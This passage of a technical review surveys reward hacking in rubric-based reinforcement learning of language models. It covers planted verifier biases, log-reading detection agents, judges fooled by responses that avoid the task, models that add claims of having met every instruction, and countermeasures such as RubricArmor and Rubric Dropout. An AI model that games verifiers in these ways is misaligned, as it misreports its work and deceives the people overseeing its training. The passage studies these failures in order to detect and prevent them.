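These models' responses got shorter, because every extra sentence is another chance to break a rule about format or word choice. The medical models' responses had grown because medical rubrics reward extra content. A monitor that checks only for responses getting longer would have missed the problem here.

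*IFDECORATOR* (2025) measured such shortcuts earlier, using test instructions with a known, easy way to pass the checks without doing the task. It counts how often the model takes that shortcut. The model receives no reward on these tests, so training can't teach it to avoid the planted shortcuts. The tests can only detect shortcuts that someone has already thought of.

### Planting a bias in the verifier

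Ordinary verifiers have many biases at once, including a liking for long responses and for responses that vouch for their own quality. This makes it hard to tell which bias a model is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

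The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one response earns 0.8 for quality and lacks the feature, while another earns 0.4 and has it. Their rewards are 0.8 and 0.9, so training favors the worse response. The researchers can also see the two parts of the reward separately, which isn't possible with a natural bias.

Wang and colleagues tested four features: certain words, a fixed structure, a warm closing phrase and praise for the response itself. For each feature, they trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for including it, once on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and once on HealthBench. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. They suggest that in the other two, the feature was too rare for the model to find in time.

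They date the start of exploitation to the step when the reward has diverged from the ordinary score and the feature has become common among the highest-scoring responses. In the table, the final scores come from IFBench for the VerInstruct runs and from HealthBench for the others. Training without a bonus raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4.

| Training data | Rewarded feature | Early odds ratio | Exploitation began | Final score |
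|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed structure | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio shows whether good responses contained the feature more often than bad ones during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means both contained it equally often. At 0.53, if 10% of the bad responses praised themselves, about 5.6% of the good ones did.

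Features with higher odds ratios were generally exploited sooner, though six runs are too few to establish the pattern firmly. While a model is still learning the task, training rewards good responses together with whatever else they contain, so a feature that often appears in them spreads. Exploitation also started earlier with a larger bonus. For certain words on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

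Self-praise took the longest to appear, but it did the most damage on both datasets. One possible reason is that it was correlated with bad responses from the start, so rewarding it also rewarded whatever made those responses bad. Self-praise also occurs when no one has planted it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reports that a model trained with another team's rubric-based reward claimed to have followed its instructions, yet scored lower on IFEval than it did before that training.

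A feature spreads faster when the model can easily produce it. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the fixed structure 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time. The fixed structure also spread much more slowly in training.

Whether a model learns to exploit a verifier's error also depends on how consistently the error occurs. In a controlled arithmetic experiment covered in Gupta and Joshi's survey, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the verifier wrongly passed any response containing one particular word. When the word triggered the false pass only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

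Like Mahmoud and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that the training reward can keep rising after quality has stopped improving. They also showed that the bias caused the harm, because they trained the same model with and without the bonus. But their bonus was worth half of the full score, and natural biases may be weaker and less consistent. Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment is closer to ordinary training, although it can't isolate causes as well.

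### Finding exploitation in training logs

A developer doesn't know which biases a verifier has, so Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for exploitation in the training logs. The agent receives the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the two parts of the reward. It compares early and late responses, hypothesizes what has changed, measures how common the change is at different steps, and searches for the point where it began.

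The best version found exploitation in all six runs. In five of them, it estimated the starting step to within 16 steps. In the run with the fixed structure, its estimate was 82 steps late but still within the range of plausible starting points, because the structure spread so gradually. A simpler monitor that read samples from 16 evenly spaced steps missed the exploitation in three of the six runs, and giving it the scores as well didn't help.

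At about five cents per run, the agent is cheap enough to use routinely. Wang and colleagues' published comparison covers only the six runs in which exploitation occurred, so the agent's false alarm rate on healthy runs is unknown. The agent also sometimes gave the wrong reason. In the HealthBench run that rewarded certain words, it identified when exploitation began to within five steps but labeled the problem as growing length.

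### When the reference is also fooled

Most of these experiments use a model as the reference for response quality, and a model in training may learn to fool that reference too. Wang and colleagues compared their ordinary judge's scores with scores given by two of them, and the average difference was 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is reassuring for typical responses, but the check covered only 24 sampled steps.

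Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case in which the reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, failed. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then used those judges to train other models. When the smaller judges scored responses without reasoning first, the models showed the usual pattern of rising reward and falling scores from GPT-OSS-120B. When the judges reasoned first, GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose too, so the training appeared to have worked.

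The responses, however, showed that the models had learned to avoid the task and to present this as the correct thing to do. One of them, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, beat the baseline in about 90% of comparisons on a creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1. The trick therefore worked even on a judge that had played no part in the training.

Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate counts only what all three models on the panel reject, so it would miss a trick like this if even one model accepted the response. Using three models offers less protection than it seems to, since Kohli found that nine models' votes were equivalent to only about two independent ones. To find such responses, people would need to read a sample of the highest-scoring ones, including those that every model accepted.

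## Trials of ways to reduce exploitation

Researchers have tested ways to prevent exploitation before training starts, to limit it during training, and to stop training before exploitation does much harm. These tests mostly used medical, scientific and general questions rather than instructions with a long list of stated requirements.

### Attacking the list before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, repair a checklist before any model trains on it. In their method, RubricArmor, one language model plays most of the roles in a loop:

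1. As the attacker, it writes a complete answer that should pass every item while failing the task, and it names the defect.
2. A separate verifier checks that the answer really passes every item.
3. As the quality judge, the model sees neither the items nor the scores. It decides whether the defect is present and does serious harm.
4. As the repairer, it revises the list. The revision stands only if the answer now fails at least one item and the model, as reviewer, agrees that the valid items are intact.

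The loop ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The original checklist covered only the name, and the repaired one also covers the location. For the hotel instruction, writing ten reviews by copying the same two would be a successful attack, and the repair would be to add a checklist item on repetition.

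Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the checklists on nine sets of response pairs, where one response in each pair was known to be better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the checklists, and GPT-4.1-mini answered the items.

| How the model wrote the list | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| From the request alone | 70.1% |
| With defects described, but no flawed answers written | 71.7% |
| With answers written to pass the list, but no deliberate defects | 72.8% |
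| Best competing method | 74.0% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

The loop needs both a concrete answer and a deliberate defect. When the model only described possible defects, some may not have been real problems, and the resulting lists did worse than the originals on two of the nine sets. The full method's gain came from better items, since it hardly lengthened the lists (from 4.36 to 4.66 items on one benchmark).

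RubricArmor's gain depends on the model. On the JudgeBench benchmark, it raised accuracy by 11.5 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but by only 0.9 with GLM-5.1, whose first lists were already much better. Because the same model writes and judges the flawed answers, the loop is also likely to miss errors that the model doesn't recognize.

The team then trained three small models on 2,000 WildChat requests. RubricArmor's lists gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9% to 33.6% with RubricArmor's lists and to 32.4% with the best competing lists. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the gains remained after adjusting for length and style. They didn't track a stronger verifier's scores during training, and GPT-4.1, which judged the results, is closely related to the GPT-4.1-mini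 that supplied the rewards.

### Predicting which weakness a model will find

Knowing a verifier's weaknesses doesn't tell a developer which of them will matter. A model can learn from a false pass only if it happens to produce a response that earns one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore calculate the "exposure" of each known pattern of bad answer before training:

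exposure = responses per step × share that show the pattern × share of those that the verifier passes

Suppose a model writes 256 responses per step. A pattern that appears in 2% of them and passes the verifier 60% of the time produces 3.1 false passes per step on average, compared with 2.3 for a pattern that appears in 1% and passes 90% of the time. The model should exploit the first pattern sooner, although the verifier is worse at catching the second.

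The researchers tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems, with verifiers that compared each answer with a reference answer. The model almost never produced any of the 14 patterns on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they first fine-tuned it to produce them at different rates. The table shows how often each method correctly identified the first pattern that the model exploited.

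| Test | Runs with exploitation | Exposure correct | Verifier's false pass rate alone correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Runs with one pattern blocked by a rule | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Runs with only two patterns planted | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Another 24 main runs had no exploitation. A verifier's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether models would exploit it. Models exploited the more accurate of two related verifiers (97.9%) in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the less accurate one (93.3%) in only one of three.

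When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had dominated an earlier run, the model exploited a different one instead, starting only 10 or 20 steps later than before. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the model later switched to a second pattern that the verifier passed more often.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, and the GRPO formula helps explain why. If the verifier accepts only one of eight attempts, that attempt gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each of the six gets about 0.5. A false pass on a problem the model can't solve therefore affects training much more than one on an easy problem, so a developer could look for exploitation on hard problems first.

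Nobody has tested exposure with checklists, where a false pass on one item earns only part of the reward. The earlier experiments by Wang and colleagues at least point the same way, since the feature hardest for their model to produce also spread much more slowly.

### Removing items at random

If the checklist never changes, a model earns the same credit at every training step for a habit that satisfies a general item. Yang, Guo and colleagues tested a countermeasure called Rubric Dropout, which removes a random share of the items from the reward at each step. It always keeps at least three items and scores all the responses to a prompt on the same remaining items.

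Scoring every response in a group on the same items keeps the rewards comparable. Suppose one hotel response has an overlong review and another has six positive reviews and four negative ones, so each fails one item. If the first were scored on four items that leave out length, and the second on four that include the requirement for five positive and five negative reviews, they would get 4/4 and 3/4. Training would then favor the first response only because its list was easier. When both are scored on the same four items, any difference in score comes from the responses, and over many steps the removals favor neither. The number of remaining items doesn't matter, because dividing every score in a group by the same number leaves the advantages unchanged.

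On average, removal only shrinks a response's lead over its group, and GRPO's scaling cancels that effect. What changes is the noise. With equal weights and independent removals, the added variance is

added variance = f(1 − f) × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

Here f is the share of items removed, and each d is the response's result on one item (1 or 0) minus the group's average. Suppose one response leads its group by 0.8 on one item, and another leads by 0.2 on each of four items. Both lead by 0.8 in total, but with f = 0.5 the added variance is 0.16 for the first and 0.04 for the second. A trick that gains credit on one item therefore gives a noisier signal than broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

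The table shows average scores late in training (steps 400 to 600) for the 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini was the verifier used in training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the stronger verifier.

| Benchmark | Items removed | GPT-4o-mini's score | Claude's score | Claude's highest score at any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, hard part | None | 68.5 | 28.2 | 31.2 |
| | 30% | 67.9 | 29.2 | 30.9 |
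| | 50% | 68.5 | 30.1 | 31.5 |
| ResearchQA | None | 87.6 | 50.4 | 67.5 |
| | 30% | 86.7 | 56.8 | 69.4 |
| | 50% | 86.9 | 57.4 | 69.8 |

GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly differ with and without dropout, so a developer who saw only those would miss the benefit. Dropout slows the decline in Claude's scores but doesn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the items removed, compared with 21.5 points with none removed.

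On the medical benchmark, removing 20% to 50% of the items raised Claude's score by 0.4 to 2.0 points. Removing 60% lowered it by 0.5, probably because too little of the list was left. Yang, Guo and colleagues recommend removing 30% to 50%, but the evidence for that range is thin, since removing 40% raised the score less than removing 20% did. They also ran nearly every setting only once. The exception was the 4B model on the medical data with half the items removed, which scored 26.2 and 23.1 in two runs, against 23.2 with no items removed. The gap between those two runs is larger than any medical gain in the study. The gain of 7.0 points on ResearchQA is harder to attribute to chance.

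Near-duplicate items weaken ordinary dropout, because removing half the items at random removes both items in a pair only about a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups items with similar wording and removes them together. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points across six combinations of subject and model size. The 2.8-point gain again comes from the setting with repeated runs, where the earlier pair of runs favored ordinary dropout by 1.1 points.

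### Adding items against self-certifying answers

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick on instructions with many requirements. In early runs, the model sometimes added claims that its response followed every instruction, which misled the verifier. The team trained a better verifier on human judgements and added two items to every checklist. These were used to check that the response had no artifacts, such as a long self-evaluation, and that it was complete, with no cut-off last sentence. Both items target text that the model writes for the verifier, whereas the universal item in *Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback* targets responses that avoid the task.

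The published evidence for the two items is one example, in which the model was asked for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. With the items, the trained model wrote five jokes. Without them, it added a note after most of the jokes about the requirements they met, then repeated the whole set several times as a "final" version. He et al. write that the items fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they don't report how often it occurred with and without them.

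The share of prompts on which the model met every requirement rose from 51.4% to 58.1% on the paper's own benchmark, AdvancedIF. That gain came from the whole method, including the trained verifier. Checklist items like these also cover only tricks that someone has already noticed.

### Updating the list during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds items to the checklist as the model changes. For each prompt, o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses, each pair containing one from the current model and one from an earlier version. It turns differences that the list doesn't cover into new items, and a second step merges duplicates. This adds about eight items to a human-written list before the model's next update.

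They trained Qwen2.5-7B with different lists and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval:

| List used in training | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed, written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Same, plus universal items | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Same, plus items from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| Same, plus items from comparisons | 55.0% | 30.4% |

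With the fixed lists, the 16-point gain disappears after adjusting for length, so the model may have learned little more than to write longer answers. A gain of about 2 points remains with the comparisons, almost the same as with the universal items. The comparisons have a clearer advantage on new prompts with human-written lists, where the model scored 63.2 with comparisons, 61.0 with the fixed lists and 59.4 with the universal items.

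Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error missing items cause in a training update has an upper limit proportional to those items' total weight. If the missing items have a total weight of 6 and the comparisons supply items that account for 4 of it, the limit falls by two thirds. The proof assumes that every new item belongs on the list and that the verifier answers correctly. The experiments show better results but don't measure exploitation directly, so they don't establish that less exploitation caused the improvement.

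*MetaRubric* (2026) revises existing items when the model's errors expose a weakness. It also changes the weights of groups of items while keeping the original requirements.

### Making items depend on one another

A weighted sum of checklist items lets a response make up for a serious omission with minor extras. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found this in medical consultations, where one response didn't mention calling 911 until after 2,165 characters. Training raised the rubric score but made the answers less appropriate than the untrained model's, judged by physicians' criteria. Grouping the same items so that they had to be satisfied together recovered a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none.

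A strict pass gives credit only when a response satisfies every item on the list. In He and colleagues' experiments, it led to a score of 58.1%, compared with 53.6% for partial credit. Their benchmark also requires every item, which favors strict scoring. Even so, partial credit did better on conversations with several turns (64.4% against 56.4%). A reward that was half strict and half partial has a published average of 55.7%, but its three category scores average 52.8%, so the mixture may have been no better than partial credit.

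### Choosing when to stop

In Yang, Guo and colleagues' experiments, stopping training at the right time would have helped more than dropout. The ordinary ResearchQA run peaked at 67.5, while the run with half the items removed averaged 57.4 late in training. The peak is hard to find without a stronger verifier, because the training verifier's score keeps rising.

The self-internalization gap, which Mahmoud and colleagues measured in their medical and science runs, can help detect exploitation. A gap of −0.3 means that each token of a response written with the rubric in view is, on average, only 74% as likely without the rubric. At −0.1, it is 90% as likely. If the model starts learning to fool the verifier, its ordinary responses stop getting closer to the ones it writes with the rubric, and the gap levels off or widens.

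The gap and the stronger judges' score peaked within 100 steps of each other in the four main runs, and larger models gave similar results. In medical training with the weak verifier, both peaked at step 250 for the 7B model and at step 200 for the 14B model. For the 32B model, the gap peaked at step 325 and the judges' score at step 400. Choosing a checkpoint by the gap gave a judges' score at most 0.13% below its peak, while choosing by the training verifier gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below. The benefit was therefore small in these runs, though it could be larger when quality falls as steeply as it did on ResearchQA.

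Mahmoud and colleagues ruled out two misleading explanations for the shrinking gap. In the weak-verifier runs, the judges' scores for responses written with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, so the gap did not shrink because those responses got worse. Responses also grew most in these runs, where the gap stopped shrinking, so length alone does not explain the change either.

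The measurement uses ten responses to each of 300 prompts and needs no outside model. A developer still has to save checkpoints, because a peak is visible only after it has passed, and no study has tested a rule for how long to wait. The gap can't reveal problems that the rubric leaves out. The log-reading agent built by Wang and colleagues might help with those, because it compares the responses themselves.

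### What each remedy covers

| Remedy | Addresses verifier error | Addresses an incomplete list | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor | Partly, through clearer items | Yes | General requests, medical questions |
| Predicting exploits from exposure | Yes | No | Mathematics |
| Rubric Dropout | Yes | No | Medical and science questions |
| AdvancedIF's two items | Yes, for known tricks | Only for the two faults they name | Instruction following |
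| Lists updated during training | No | Yes | General requests, expert questions |
| Grouped items | No | No, it changes how items combine | Medical consultations |
| Self-internalization gap | Yes | No | Medical and science questions |

Only AdvancedIF's items have been tested on instructions with many stated requirements, and that test didn't isolate their effect. RubricArmor and the updated lists improved answers to general requests, but this gives little information about whether a model meets each requirement.

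Rubric Dropout may be hard to transfer to instruction following. The medical rubrics had about 30 items each, while instruction checklists often have five to eight. Removing half of the eight hotel items would leave four, so in half of the training steps the reward would not depend on whether the text contained hotel reviews. Under a strict pass, a response that failed one item would also get full marks in half of the steps.
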